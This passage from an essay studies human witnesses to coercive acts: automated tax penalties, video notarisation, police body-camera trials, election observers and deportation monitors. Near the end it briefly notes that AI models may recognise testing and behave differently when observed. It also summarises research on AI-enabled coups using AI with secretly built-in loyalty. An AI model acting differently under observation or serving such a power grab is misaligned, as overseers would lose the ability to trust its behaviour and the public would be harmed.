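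The exemption for automatic penalties matters more for automated coercion. In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), the Tax Court applied it to a penalty that a computer program had calculated without an examiner. The exemption is reasonable for a late-filing penalty, which depends on a date and a sum. There is also no examiner who might use the penalty as a bargaining chip. But the IRS has applied the exemption to negligence penalties too, and negligence depends on whether the taxpayer made a reasonable attempt to follow the law. The National Taxpayer Advocate, who heads the IRS's independent Taxpayer Advocate Service, objects in *Reconsidering the IRS’s Approach to Supervisory Review* (2023) that a computer cannot judge this.

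Under IRS policy, a supervisor reviews a computer-generated negligence penalty only if the taxpayer responds to the notice. The lobby group NTU complains that the taxpayer can therefore be the first human to see the penalty. People who have moved may never see the notice. Others reply on time, but because of a backlog the IRS imposes the penalty before anyone reads the reply. Michigan's fraud software similarly penalized people who did not answer its questionnaires.

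The law therefore requires an examiner and a supervisor when a person proposes a negligence penalty, but possibly nobody when a computer does. An agency can avoid the signature requirement by removing the examiner. The Advocate wants an employee to determine every negligence penalty and a supervisor to approve it. A legislature could achieve this by basing the exemption on whether a penalty requires judgement, regardless of who or what calculates it.

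### Notarising by video

The law has traditionally required a signer to be in the same room as the notary. Many states now allow remote online notarisation, in which the two meet by live video. The Uniform Law Commission's *Amendments to Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts* (2021) offers states a model for this. According to the Commission, a notary can identify a signer through personal knowledge or a credible witness's sworn statement. Notaries can also use software to inspect an identity document and test the signer's knowledge of their own history.

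A notary can do most of their in-person work over a video link. They can talk to the signer, compare the signer's face with a photograph, ask whether the signer understands the document, and refuse if something seems wrong. But they cannot handle the identity card, and may not see a relative behind the camera telling the signer what to say.

In return, the notary must keep a recording as well as a journal. Thun (2024) suggests in *3 Important Things Notaries Need to Know About AI Fraud* that the recording may deter impostors. It would also deter the kind of notarising that went on at Wells Fargo. A notary who claimed 1,000 notarisations in a day would need 1,000 recordings, which would run to more than 33 hours at two minutes each. An auditor could find the problem just by counting the recordings.

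The obvious danger is that the face on the screen is synthetic. According to the National Notary Association's *Digitally Disguised* (2024), criminals could plausibly use deepfakes (realistic AI-generated images or voices) to pose as a property's owner and sell it. There seem to be no good public figures on how often this has happened. Companies are already selling defences. In October 2025, Secured Signing (2025) announced a tool that analyses the signer's face and voice during the session and labels them authentic, suspicious or fake.

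Such tools may help, but their value depends on how often they raise false alarms. If one session in 10,000 involves a deepfake, a detector that catches 90 per cent of deepfakes but also flags 1 per cent of honest signers would flag about 100 honest people for each impostor. After dozens of false alarms, a notary may stop taking the warnings seriously.

If a deepfake gets past the notary, the recording can hurt the victim, because it appears to show the real owner agreeing to the sale. Experts with better tools may be able to expose the deepfake later, but only if someone has kept the original file. The notary can honestly certify that a person who looked and sounded like the owner appeared on the screen, but now depends partly on software to conclude that it was the owner.

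### What an honest statement could contain

A witness to an automated act has the same difficulty, since the system supplies most of the important facts. The *Proctor Affidavit*, from a loan servicer, acknowledges that many of the company's processes are automated and claims personal knowledge only of information employees typed in. A witness could go further and sort the facts by source. The table uses a hypothetical example in which an electricity company sends someone to a home while it cuts off the power remotely.

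| Statement | How the witness knows | Who could answer questions about it |
|---|---|---|
| I knocked at 10.05 and nobody answered. | Was at the door | The witness |
| The hall light went out at 10.20. | Saw it through the window | The witness |
| My screen showed a debt of $412. | Read it | The witness, but only about the display |
| The household owes $412. | Does not know | Someone who understands the billing system |
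| The company sent a warning 14 days ago. | Does not know | Someone who can check the mailing records |

The witness should sign only the first three statements. The company would need a second person with access to the accounts to swear to the other two, much as the Ocwen standards require separate affidavits. That person should also say what they checked and how, because "I looked at the payment records" is much stronger evidence than "I looked at the total".

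A statement like this would make rubber-stamping easier for a court to see, though it would not make the witness more observant. In an honest affidavit, Stephan would have said that he had compared a few figures with a computer screen, had not read the rest and had not sworn an oath before a notary. A judge who read that would have had good reason to refuse summary judgment without anyone having to question Stephan.

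## Whether being watched changes behaviour

A witness's signature matters only after a coercive step, when somebody reads it or questions the witness. A witness might also have an effect beforehand, because people who expect to be watched may take more care, even if the witness signs nothing and cannot stop the action.

Presence deters people in this way only if they know someone is watching, expect somebody to examine the record, and expect to suffer for any misconduct it shows. Suppose a police officer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a camera is running, a 5 per cent chance that anyone will watch the footage, and a 20 per cent chance of punishment if someone does. The chance of punishment is then 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.9 per cent. Making sure the camera always runs raises this only to 1 per cent, while doubling the share of footage that someone watches raises it to 1.8 per cent.

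*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock) cites research in which people who believed they were being watched gave more to charity, stole less and followed recycling rules more closely. But a police officer in a struggle has less time to think about appearances than someone sorting recycling.

### The Washington trial

When the police in Washington, DC, introduced body cameras district by district in 2015 and 2016, Yokum and colleagues worked with them to randomly assign 1,189 officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without. They followed each district for at least seven months. The officers with cameras used them, uploading about 665 videos each a year, compared with 14 for officers without them.

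The cameras had no detectable effect on the use of force or on complaints. The best estimate was 74 more uses of force a year per 1,000 officers, with a standard error of 87 and a 95 per cent interval from about 97 fewer to 245 more. For complaints, the estimate was 57 more, with an interval from about 23 fewer to 137 more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the cameras could still have prevented up to about one use of force a year for every ten officers.

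Officers without cameras often worked beside officers who had them. About a third of calls involved only officers with cameras, a third only officers without, and a third both. If a camera restrains everyone at the scene, the comparison group was partly restrained too, and the difference between the groups would understate the cameras' effect.

On about half of the calls they attended, officers without cameras were joined by a colleague who had one. If a camera reduces force by 20 per cent among everyone present, force would fall by 20 per cent for the officers with cameras and by roughly 10 per cent for the others. The trial would then show officers with cameras using only about 11 per cent less force than those without. It could understate the effect even more if force is most common on calls that need several officers, since those calls are also the most likely to include officers from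 both groups. But Yokum and colleagues also compared force and complaints within each group before and after the cameras arrived, and found no difference.

The trial may also have missed an effect on excessive force because it counted all reported force, most of which may have been lawful. An officer has little reason to avoid force that a supervisor would approve. If 5 per cent of force were excessive and cameras prevented half of that excessive force, total force would fall by only 2.5 per cent, which a trial of this size could easily fail to detect. But the researchers also looked at complaints that investigators had upheld, and found no clear effect there either.

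Cameras may have more influence when officers can easily choose not to act. A 2025 study by Headley, Baker and Kang, summarised in Georgetown University's *Technology & Justice*, compared American police agencies that adopted cameras at different times. Arrests of Black people fell, particularly for alcohol-related offences, where officers have a lot of discretion, but there was no similar fall for more serious crimes. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes around the time the cameras arrived may explain the result.

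### Letting officers choose when to record

A camera cannot deter an officer who can leave it off. *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) examined this problem in ten trials with 2,122 officers. Each week the researchers randomly assigned shifts to be worked with or without cameras. On camera shifts, officers were supposed to record every encounter from the moment they left the car and to tell people they were being recorded.

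Across the ten sites, cameras did not change officers' use of force on average. But many departments had let officers decide when to record, so the researchers grouped the sites by how closely officers had followed the instructions.

| What officers did | Sites | Frontline officers | Force on camera shifts, compared with other shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the rules on all shifts | 3 | 160 | 37% lower |
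| Chose when to record on camera shifts, but followed the rules on other shifts | 3 | 315 | 71% higher |
| Chose when to record on all shifts | 4 | 1,647 | No detectable change |

These results fit the idea that cameras restrain officers who cannot switch them off. But the 37 per cent fall comes from only three sites, two of which had fewer than 25 officers each. Compliance with the research protocol was not randomly assigned either, and a department that gets its officers to follow a protocol may also be better at getting them to follow the rules on force.

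The 71 per cent rise is harder to explain. Ariel and colleagues suggest that officers tend to switch on a camera when an encounter is already getting worse. That would explain why recorded encounters are more violent, but the researchers compared whole shifts, including unrecorded encounters. Their other suggestion, that producing a camera in the middle of an argument makes people angrier, would better explain the rise. Officers may also have reported force more fully when it might be on video. Because the researchers measured force per arrest, the rate would also rise if officers with cameras made fewer arrests.

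The Washington result also counts against discretion as the whole explanation. Officers there had to start recording as soon as a call came in, and they uploaded roughly as many videos as the rules implied. If strict recording were enough to reduce force, force should have fallen in Washington as it did at the three sites. Some officers may have started recording late, which a count of videos would not reveal. Even so, a trial with more than 2,000 officers deserves more weight than three sites with 160 officers in total.

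Reviews of the wider research are similarly inconclusive. *Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) found substantial uncertainty about whether cameras reduce police use of force. Cameras could reduce complaints, but it was unclear whether officers behaved better or people reported less. According to the Council on Criminal Justice, a later analysis put the average fall in force at 9.6 per cent, but this depended mainly on one study that may not have met the earlier review's standards. In one trial listed on CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, complaints fell but recorded force rose.

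The most recent review is by Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*. They combined 18 American studies of police reforms, ten of which concerned cameras. Use of force was 11 per cent lower with a reform than without one (interval from a 25 per cent fall to a 5 per cent rise). Complaints were 18 per cent lower, with a wider interval. These averages cover training and other reforms as well as cameras, so they do not show the effect of cameras alone.

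### What happens when somebody reviews the footage

Most officers can reasonably expect that nobody will watch an ordinary body-camera recording. Watts, del Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Does automated feedback impact the acceptability of AI-generated police body worn camera*, cite estimates that people inside and outside police departments review 5 per cent of footage or less. Phoenix police uploaded more than 483,000 hours in 2020. Watching all of it at normal speed would take about 240 people working full time for a year.

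A lack of review may better explain why cameras might fail to make officers more polite than why they might fail to reduce force. The Policing Project's *Rethinking Response Part Two* notes that many agencies review footage only after certain events, such as an arrest. An officer who reports using force may therefore expect someone to watch the footage, even in a department where nobody ever watches routine traffic stops.

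Software can now check every recording. Truleo sells a system that transcribes the audio and searches the text for language such as insults and threats. It rates an encounter as highly professional if the officer uses at least 25 words before taking official action, neither uses nor threatens force, and avoids impolite language. A supervisor must confirm any finding of substandard conduct.

*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports two randomised trials of this kind of review. At one agency, which was under a consent decree (a court-enforced agreement to reform), the number of substandard encounters fell. At the other, which had no such oversight, the number of highly professional encounters rose instead. The trials took place in Aurora, Colorado, and Richland County, South Carolina, according to NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos*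 (2024).

In Aurora, incidents of profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language fell by 57 per cent among 220 officers over six months, according to The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*. The city had let its $250,000 contract end before the results came out.

A smaller trial in two Arizona departments gave weaker results. *AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports that officers received more high ratings than other officers if they and their sergeants could see the reviews of their footage, but the difference could have been due to chance. Force fell significantly in one department, but the combined results for the two departments weakened when the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

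The trial had only 90 officers, and in one department the software emailed praise for good conduct to officers in both groups. As in Washington, the comparison group therefore received some of the treatment, which would make any effect harder to see.

These trials are the best evidence that review matters, but most of the improvement is in scores that the software produces. NHPR reports that some officers told researchers they were deliberately following Truleo's rules. An officer can reach 25 words by giving a driver a clear explanation or by talking about the weather. That may not matter much if the officer also avoids insulting the driver, but a higher score does not prove that there were fewer wrongful stops.

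Police in Seattle tried the software without the officers' union knowing, and the department cancelled its contract after the news came out. The union's president accused the department of spying. Secret review can catch misconduct, but it cannot deter officers who don't know about it.

### Who controls the recording

An agency that has bought cameras can still weaken their deterrent effect by letting officers decide when to record, choosing which recordings supervisors watch, or controlling whether outsiders see them. Rules usually start with when officers must record. Cain (2026) reports in *Do body cameras change police behaviour?* that police in the Australian state of New South Wales promised in June 2026 to make recording mandatory whenever officers use force or another police power. The promise followed a television investigation into excessive force.

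Officers can usually watch their footage before they write a report. Anderson et al. (2025) describe concerns that this can change an officer's account and even their memory. In one study, people who reviewed footage changed their reports to include only details that the camera had captured. Such a report adds little to the video. An officer who acted wrongly outside the frame also knows what the video missed, and there may be no other account of it unless someone else, such as an Indian search witness, was watching.

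Access by outsiders matters because an agency may not want to punish its own staff or publicise its mistakes. In 2013, a federal court found the New York police department's stop-and-frisk practices unconstitutional and appointed an independent monitor. The reforms that followed included cameras. In *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?*, Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2026) used AI to analyse recordings of these stops. The court had approved the study in 2021, according to the University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities*. Research like this can expose a pattern the department has overlooked, but an officer deciding whether to search someone is unlikely to worry about a report published five years later.

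Footage can help people even when it does not deter anyone. Harrington and Shaffer (2026), in *Learning About Police Bias*, found that introducing cameras across North Carolina reduced incarceration rates for Black people by 10.5 per cent. Prosecutors usually depend on what the police tell them, so a video may lead them to drop a case that looked strong in a written report, sparing someone prison even if the officer behaved no differently. British energy suppliers' recordings of welfare visits could be useful in the same way if auditors check them.

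### Election observers in Moscow

The strongest evidence that people without authority can deter wrongdoing comes from elections. Before Russia's parliamentary election in December 2011, Ruben Enikolopov and colleagues randomly selected 156 of Moscow's 3,164 ordinary polling stations. Volunteers from the group Citizen Observer went to watch the voting and counting there. The organisers kept the choice of stations secret from both officials and volunteers until the last possible moment.

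Election observers in Moscow could take photographs, call the police or telephone the head of their organisation, but they could not stop the count. According to Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant electoral fraud in Moscow* (2013), the ruling party's share of the vote was 10.8 percentage points lower where the observers went. Its official share across the city was 46.6 per cent. The researchers treat the difference as a minimum estimate of fraud, because some fraud probably continued in front of the observers.

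Fraud continued at many stations that had observers. Observers at 43 of the 156 stations reported violations serious enough to compromise the count, and at 38 others they could not get a copy of the official result. Officials removed some observers before the end. Maria Petrova, one of the researchers, said that the ruling party's vote was lower even at some stations where observers could not stay or intervene, and suggested that the people committing fraud "were a little bit afraid".

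Neither the Washington trial nor the ten camera trials taken together found a clear effect like this. Several things may explain the difference. Stuffing a ballot box has no lawful purpose, whereas police sometimes have to use force. An election official has all day to decide against fraud. The election observers came from outside the organisation they were watching, and officials could not count on controlling their photographs or phone calls.

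But the result may not apply widely. In the same election, Buzin, Brondum and Robertson (*Election observer effects*, 2016) randomly assigned 768 observers to polling stations in 21 Russian cities and found only small effects on turnout and on the ruling party's vote. Those stations may have had less fraud to prevent, or their officials may have been less afraid of being caught. The small difference between observed and unobserved stations is consistent with both explanations.

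### Moving the fraud elsewhere

An observer can stop fraud at one polling station without reducing total fraud, because party workers may move it elsewhere. The Moscow observers covered about 5 per cent of stations. If all stations were the same size and party workers had moved every prevented fraudulent vote to unobserved stations, the ruling party's share at each of those stations would have risen by only about 0.6 points. The gap between observed and unobserved stations would still have been roughly 11 points, but the city-wide result would have been the same as without observers.

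There is no sign that this happened in Moscow, and the secrecy would have made it difficult to organise. But Ichino and Schündeln, in *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, found that it did happen to some extent in Ghana in 2008. They studied voter registration, which parties can abuse by signing up ineligible people or registering the same person in several places. Officials had expected about 800,000 new voters and registered nearly two million, though some of these were people replacing lost cards.

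The researchers randomly chose 13 constituencies to receive observers and 26 to receive none. Within the 13, they randomly chose about a quarter of the electoral areas for visits. This let them compare observed areas with their neighbours and with places that had no observers nearby. The observers arrived unannounced, stayed for an hour or two on the first visit and filled in a checklist. Ghanaian rules barred them from interfering.

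In constituencies with observers, the number of registered voters grew about 3.5 percentage points less in observed areas than in unobserved ones. But an area's growth was about 2.7 points higher for each observed area within five kilometres. Parties often drove supporters to registration centres in vans and buses, so a driver who found an observer at one centre could go to the next.

Observers also seem to have discouraged false registration more generally. Registration growth was about 4.1 points lower across constituencies with observers, perhaps because party workers did not know where the next observer would appear. This estimate is less certain than the other two. If it is right, an unobserved area with one observed neighbour still had about 1.4 points less growth than an area in a constituency with no observers. An unobserved area with two observed neighbours would have had about 1.3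 points more growth, so the observers would have left people there worse off.

Ichino and Schündeln estimate that the observers prevented about 4,600 registrations in the 13 constituencies, even after accounting for those that moved elsewhere. A simpler comparison using the same data treated areas that had received displaced registrations as if observers had not affected them. It therefore underestimated the observers' effect in the areas they visited, giving a figure of only 1.6 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

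*Electoral fraud or violence* describes another experiment, during Ghana's 2012 elections, in which observers reduced both fraud and violence at the polling stations they watched. Where one party was dominant, it used its local network to move fraud to stations without observers. In competitive areas, party activists moved violence there instead, which takes less organisation.

In other cases people move the wrongdoing to a different time. The Russian town of Vlasikha held a council election over three days in September 2024 and stored the ballots overnight. *Dual approach to proving electoral fraud via statistics and forensics* (2024) reports evidence of fraud at eight of nine polling stations, including pairs of security bags with identical serial numbers. Someone could open one bag, change the ballots and seal them in the other. An observer who watched the ballot box all day and checked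 the bag's number the next morning would have noticed nothing wrong.

### Deterring the people behind a machine

A program has no reputation to protect, so a witness has to deter the people who design it, choose its settings and decide where to use it. That is harder than deterring a police officer or a polling official, because these people may make their decisions far from the witness and long before the event. Suppose a manager at an electricity company chooses how large a debt must be before the system cuts off a home. Months later, a visitor sees the power go off in a home where someone depends on a ventilator. The prospect of such a visitor will influence the manager's choice only if visitors' reports reach someone who can connect them with the setting and hold the manager accountable. Managers have little to fear from reports that nobody analyses, such as the visitors' comments that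 one Australian distributor has not matched to outcomes.

In another respect, machines are easier to check, because a system with the same settings will often repeat the same mistake, while two police officers may behave differently. If 1 per cent of disconnections hit households that have already paid, and witnesses attend 300 disconnections chosen at random, there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one witness will be present at such a mistake. If that witness recognises and reports it, engineers can look for the same fault in every other case. A company that knows this has a good reason to test its system properly before using it.

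The company could also make the system behave differently in front of witnesses. Ghanaian party workers needed a van to avoid an observer, but an engineer could program a robot to use less force whenever it detects a witness's badge. Recent AI models often recognise when someone is testing them, so their behaviour under observation may not show how they behave elsewhere, even if nobody at the company intended a difference.

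Secrecy helps if witnesses attend only some steps. As in Moscow, the people who run the system should not learn which steps will be witnessed until the last possible moment, and the system should not receive the schedule either. Secrecy is no use if the operator can switch to a kind of coercion that needs no witness, much as the American tax authority can avoid needing a supervisor's signature by leaving a penalty to a computer.

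Outsiders can look for displacement by comparing steps with and without a witness, but they need records of both. The Moscow researchers could measure the effect of their 156 visits only because officials also published results for the other stations. For an automated system, the equivalent would be a log of every fine, disconnection or use of force, and the result of any appeal. If 1 per cent of witnessed disconnections later turned out to be wrong, against 4 per cent of unwitnessed ones, someone should investigate what the company did differently when no witness was present. Comparing appeals alone might be misleading, because a witness may also tell people how to appeal, so an auditor should check a random sample from each group.

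If a law required a witness at every step from the first day, there would be no unwitnessed steps for comparison. Washington's police had to introduce their body cameras gradually, so they were able to run a large trial at little extra cost by randomly choosing which officers got them first. A government could introduce witnesses in the same way, starting in randomly chosen districts some distance from those used for comparison.

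## Refusing, stopping and reporting when force is used

On 16 March 1968, helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson saw American soldiers killing unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. He landed between some villagers and the soldiers advancing on them, and told his crew to open fire if the soldiers attacked. He also reported the killing to his superiors, and commanders ordered the troops to stop. By then the soldiers had killed several hundred people.

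The soldiers had kept killing in full view of the helicopters above. Thompson could save some of the villagers because he had a radio, an armed crew and an aircraft he could put between them and the soldiers. His later reports achieved less, because they went to officers who covered up the massacre. The army opened a serious investigation only a year later, after Ron Ridenhour, a soldier who had heard about My Lai from others, wrote to members of Congress and senior officials.

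### From silence to veto

A rule that requires a witness can give that person anything from no power at all to the last word.

| What the witness may do | What this needs in order to work |
|---|---|
| Watch in silence | People who fear what the witness might later tell a court |
| Report afterwards | Protection from reprisal, and a recipient who must answer |
| Object formally during the step | Time before the harm, and someone on duty who must reply |
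| Pause the step | A working control, and a safe state in which the machine can wait |
| Veto the step | A working control, and a rule against replacing a witness who refuses |

Some kinds of force happen too quickly for a witness to object. A visitor watching a company disconnect power remotely might have ten minutes to object, and the company can restore the power if the objection comes late. When a robot fires a net at a suspect, the witness has perhaps a second, and a late objection cannot undo a gunshot. In such cases the witness would need the authority to stop the machine before it encounters anyone.

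A pause is often better than a veto, because witnesses make mistakes too. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 coercive steps are wrongful, and that a witness halts eight of these but also halts 5 per cent of the lawful ones. The witness then makes about 50 mistaken halts and eight correct ones. If each halt lasts 15 minutes while a senior official reviews the case, the total delay is less than 15 hours. If each halt is final, about 50 lawful arrests or seizures never happen, and the agency will soon press for the rule's repeal.

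A veto also has little effect if the agency can replace a witness who refuses. If 30 per cent of witnesses would refuse to let a step go ahead, the chance that three in a row would refuse is under 3 per cent. The first refusal should therefore stand until a judge or another outsider has ruled on it.

Formal objections are easier to make, but the person in charge can ignore them. A rule could require that person to write down why they went ahead despite an objection. The explanation would take a few minutes to write and would give a court a named person to question.

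### Monitors on deportation flights

European deportation monitors are probably the closest existing example of official witnesses to physical force. Article 8(6) of the EU's 2008 return directive requires every member state except Ireland to have "an effective forced-return monitoring system". The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights reviews these systems every year, most recently in *Forced Return Monitoring Systems* (2025), which covers 2024.

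Monitors come from ombudsman's offices, government bodies or charities, depending on the country. Frontex, the EU's border agency, also has a pool of monitors for the operations it supports. A monitor may watch officers collect a person from detention, search them, drive them to the airport and put them on the plane. Some stay on board until officers hand the person over to the other country's authorities.

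Monitors can generally talk to the person being removed and raise a concern with the leader of the escorts, but they cannot order the escorts to loosen a restraint or cancel the removal. Afterwards they write a report, which on Frontex operations goes to the agency's director, its fundamental rights officer and the national authorities. The director, who is usually not on the plane, can suspend or end Frontex's support if there are serious violations.

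Many removals have no monitor. Croatia, France, Italy, Poland and Spain monitored none in 2024, although together they forcibly returned about 43,000 people, according to the Eurostat figures that FRA quotes. Seven other countries each monitored fewer than ten operations. The national bodies had 101 working monitors, down from 139 the year before. One in four operations that Frontex supported had no monitor.

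Monitors are not always present where the risk is highest. In 2024 they monitored 763 operations on commercial flights, up from just under 600, but only 26 on charter flights, half as many as in 2023. FRA considers commercial flights generally less risky, partly because other passengers can see what happens. On a charter flight, the monitor may be the only outsider. In at least six countries, monitors concentrated on the stages before departure and were rarely on the flight. This is a defensible use of a small staff, since officers often use force while collecting and boarding people, but it leaves monitors relying on the escorts' account of what happens during the flight.

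The monitors' independence also varies. In Germany and Sweden, they belong to the same agency that handles part of the return procedure. Frontex's pool of monitors is part of the agency whose operations it watches, and FRA has argued since 2018 that an outside body should run it. Guarantees of independence are strongest in countries that use their national preventive mechanism, a body that inspects places of detention under a UN treaty against torture, but these bodies may be short of money. Several countries pay for monitoring partly or wholly from an EU migration fund, and in 2024 monitoring lapsed for months in Lithuania, Slovenia and Greece as funding ran out.

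A monitor also needs to know when a removal will take place. Monitoring bodies in seven countries, including Germany, Greece and Spain, had problems getting this information in time. Even when the authorities gave the date promptly, they sometimes did not say that a person being removed was ill or otherwise vulnerable, or said so only when asked.

### What the monitors' reports changed

Monitors find things that the authorities would rather not publicise. They reported disproportionate restraint in Cyprus, Czechia and Greece, and German monitors described children watching officers use force on adults. They also found that escorts paid attention to people's rights in their daily work, which makes the monitors' criticism more credible.

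It is much less clear how often the authorities act on these findings. Austria's monitors hold follow-up meetings with the authorities, and monitors at several German airports discuss their findings with officials, usually every three months. Most monitoring bodies told FRA that the authorities had received their recommendations well, but a few had heard nothing back and seen no change. Eight systems, including Austria's and Sweden's, do not publish their findings in a report, so outsiders cannot check whether the same problem recurs every year.

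The International Centre for Migration Policy Development (ICMPD), an intergovernmental organisation, is more positive. Its report *Breaking new ground perspectives for fundamental rights monitoring in return* concludes that monitoring has helped to prevent ill-treatment, protect vulnerable people and get them medical care. This is plausible, because an escort can easily fetch a doctor or loosen a belt when a monitor asks. But ICMPD develops training for monitors, and nobody seems to have compared the use of restraints on similar flights with and without a monitor. FRA reports the number of monitored operations, but not how often monitors objected or how the escorts responded.

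A British case shows how late a report can come. Prison inspectors examined a September 2026 flight that took 21 men from Birmingham to Paris. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *HMI Prisons inspection report raises concerns over use of force*, one of the men was frail and had no history of violence. When he did not respond to a request to leave his cell, staff with helmets and shields went in and handcuffed him. They carried him out, then put him in a waist belt and leg restraints, and kept him restrained until the handover in France. The inspectors found that he had offered no active resistance and that the restraint was neither necessary nor proportionate. They published their findings in November, when these could help only later passengers, and by then the government had closed the scheme that included the flight.

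The same inspection suggests that repeated visits do some good. Arrangements for interpreters had improved since the previous inspection, though staff still used interpreters too little. The inspectors also reviewed footage from four earlier flights and found a use of force that nobody had reported, which a monitor on one flight could not have done.

Unlike a monitor, a plane's captain has the authority to refuse to carry a passenger if they think the flight would be unsafe. Pilots in Germany stopped 222 planned deportations in this way between January and September 2017, according to government figures that Deutsche Welle reported that year. Captains do not work for the police, and a plane cannot leave without one. But the authorities can book another flight, and captains are supposed to judge safety rather than whether the deportation is fair.

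### The EU's new return regulation

A new EU law, Regulation 2026/2280, will soon replace the 2008 directive. It appeared in the Official Journal on 15 October 2026 (InfoEUROPA, *Reglamento retorno de los nacionales de terceros países en situación irregular*, 2026) and came into force the next day (Castellaneta, *The Return Regulation comes into force today*, 2026).

In June, the European Parliament adopted the text in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Article 15 requires states to provide "an independent forced-return monitoring system" and lets them use existing bodies, such as those that monitor the screening of new arrivals. Most of the regulation's provisions, including the one on monitoring, start to apply only after 12 months, so the directive's monitoring duty continues until October 2027.

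Article 15 adds the word "independent", which is an improvement and could oblige Germany and Sweden to move their monitors elsewhere. But it drops the word "effective", and it does not set a minimum number of operations to monitor, require monitors to board planes or make the authorities respond to reports. ICMPD had expected the new laws to expand monitoring significantly. Article 15 gives little reason to expect that, since five countries monitored no operations in 2024 even though they had a duty to monitor effectively.

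The regulation also lets states send people to "return hubs" in countries outside the EU. If a hub will send people on to another country, the agreement with the host must provide for an independent body to monitor how the agreement works in practice. This requirement already applies, but an agreement can meet it without placing a monitor with the officers who use force.

### Police officers who must stop a colleague

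Deportation monitors may report but not intervene. American police officers, by contrast, often have a duty to step in when a colleague uses excessive force. Federal courts have held since the 1970s that an officer may be liable for failing to stop a colleague's unlawful force if the officer had a realistic opportunity to do so. Many police departments and some states have added their own rules.

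Minneapolis had such a rule when Derek Chauvin killed George Floyd in May 2020 by kneeling on his neck for more than nine minutes. One of the three other officers there, Thomas Lane, asked twice whether they should roll Floyd onto his side, and gave way when Chauvin refused. Lane and J. Alexander Kueng had just finished their training, and Chauvin had been Kueng's training officer. The officers had the time, the legal authority and the physical means to stop Chauvin, but they lacked, or felt they lacked, the standing to overrule a senior colleague.

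Passers-by also told the officers to stop, and an off-duty firefighter offered to help, but they had no authority and the fourth officer kept them back. A teenager, Darnella Frazier, filmed the killing, and her video discredited the police department's first statement, which had described a "medical incident". A federal jury later convicted two of the three officers of failing to intervene, and all three of failing to give medical aid.

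Officers who intervene have good reason to fear reprisals. In 2006, Buffalo police officer Cariol Horne tried to stop a colleague who, she said, was choking a handcuffed man. The department fired her in 2008, shortly before she qualified for a full pension, and a court restored the pension only in 2021. *Police Attitudes Toward Abuse of Authority* (Weisburd, Greenspan and colleagues, 2000) reports a national survey of 925 officers. About two-thirds agreed that an officer who reported a colleague's misconduct was likely to get the cold shoulder, and about 61 per cent said that officers did not always report even serious criminal abuses.

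Colorado's 2020 law requires officers to intervene against excessive force and report having done so, and it bars their employers from retaliating. Failing to intervene is a crime. In 2022 a former officer in the city of Loveland received 45 days in jail for not stopping a colleague's violent arrest of a 73-year-old woman with dementia.

Evidence that these duties reduce force is weak. In 2016 the campaign group Campaign Zero compared large American police departments and found that a duty to intervene was associated with about 9 per cent fewer killings by police. Departments that adopt one such rule tend to adopt others, and may differ in other ways, so the rule itself may have had no effect. Some departments also train officers to speak up before a colleague loses control, which seems sensible because speaking to someone is easier than pulling them away. Evaluations of this training seem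 mostly to measure officers' attitudes and confidence, but it would be more useful to measure how often officers intervene and whether injuries fall.

Stopping a robot would be easier in some ways than stopping a person, because a robot will not ostracise the witness who intervenes. But the witness may work for the robot's owner, and other staff may resent someone who keeps interrupting their work. Reasonable suspicion at the time should therefore be enough to justify pressing the stop button, and the witness should not have to prove afterwards that the robot was doing something unlawful.

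### Force that needs many people

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their threats. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's members refused, and the coup collapsed within days. Its leaders still had tanks in the streets, but they needed people willing to attack.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have served their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, officials, police and soldiers. People whom the state needs can bargain, stall or leave. If AI does this work instead, a government can neglect or repress its citizens with fewer consequences for itself. This could happen without anyone planning it, as each ministry replaces expensive staff with cheaper machines.

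*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) describes how a small group could deliberately seize power by using AI systems loyal to its leader instead of persuading thousands of soldiers and officials. The group might secretly build in that loyalty, or have exclusive access to much better AI for planning and cyberattacks. Ordinary coups can fail because someone leaks the plan or troops change sides, and both risks shrink when fewer people take part.

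Soldiers and police often obey orders to use force. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion told his men to shoot the Jews of the Polish town of Józefów, but offered to excuse those who did not feel able to do it. Only about a dozen of roughly 500 accepted, according to Christopher Browning's history of the battalion, *Ordinary Men* (1992). The others killed about 1,500 people, although Browning estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of those in the firing squads later avoided or stopped shooting.

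Even a senior officer's refusal may not stop the use of force. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded the Chinese army's 38th Group Army, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities removed him from command and later imprisoned him, and his troops went into the city under other officers.

These cases show that needing people to carry out orders is an unreliable restraint on rulers, especially when those who refuse are few and replaceable. But the cases may understate its value, because a ruler who expects some troops to refuse may never give the order, and orders that were never given leave little historical record. The expectation of refusal matters most when soldiers are unsure who will win, because each has more reason to hold back if the others might.

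### Whether one witness could replace them

A single witness is less likely to reveal an unlawful operation than someone in a large force is. Suppose that each of 500 soldiers has a 1 per cent chance of telling a journalist or a court about the operation. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will talk is more than 99 per cent. If machines replace the soldiers and the only witness is one person who is just as likely to talk as each soldier was, the chance is 1 per cent.

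If 10 per cent of 500 soldiers refuse, the other 450 can probably carry on. A single witness with a working veto and a 10 per cent chance of refusing would stop one such operation in ten. A veto can therefore be more effective than scattered refusals by soldiers, though it is much less effective than a whole unit refusing together, as the Alpha unit did.

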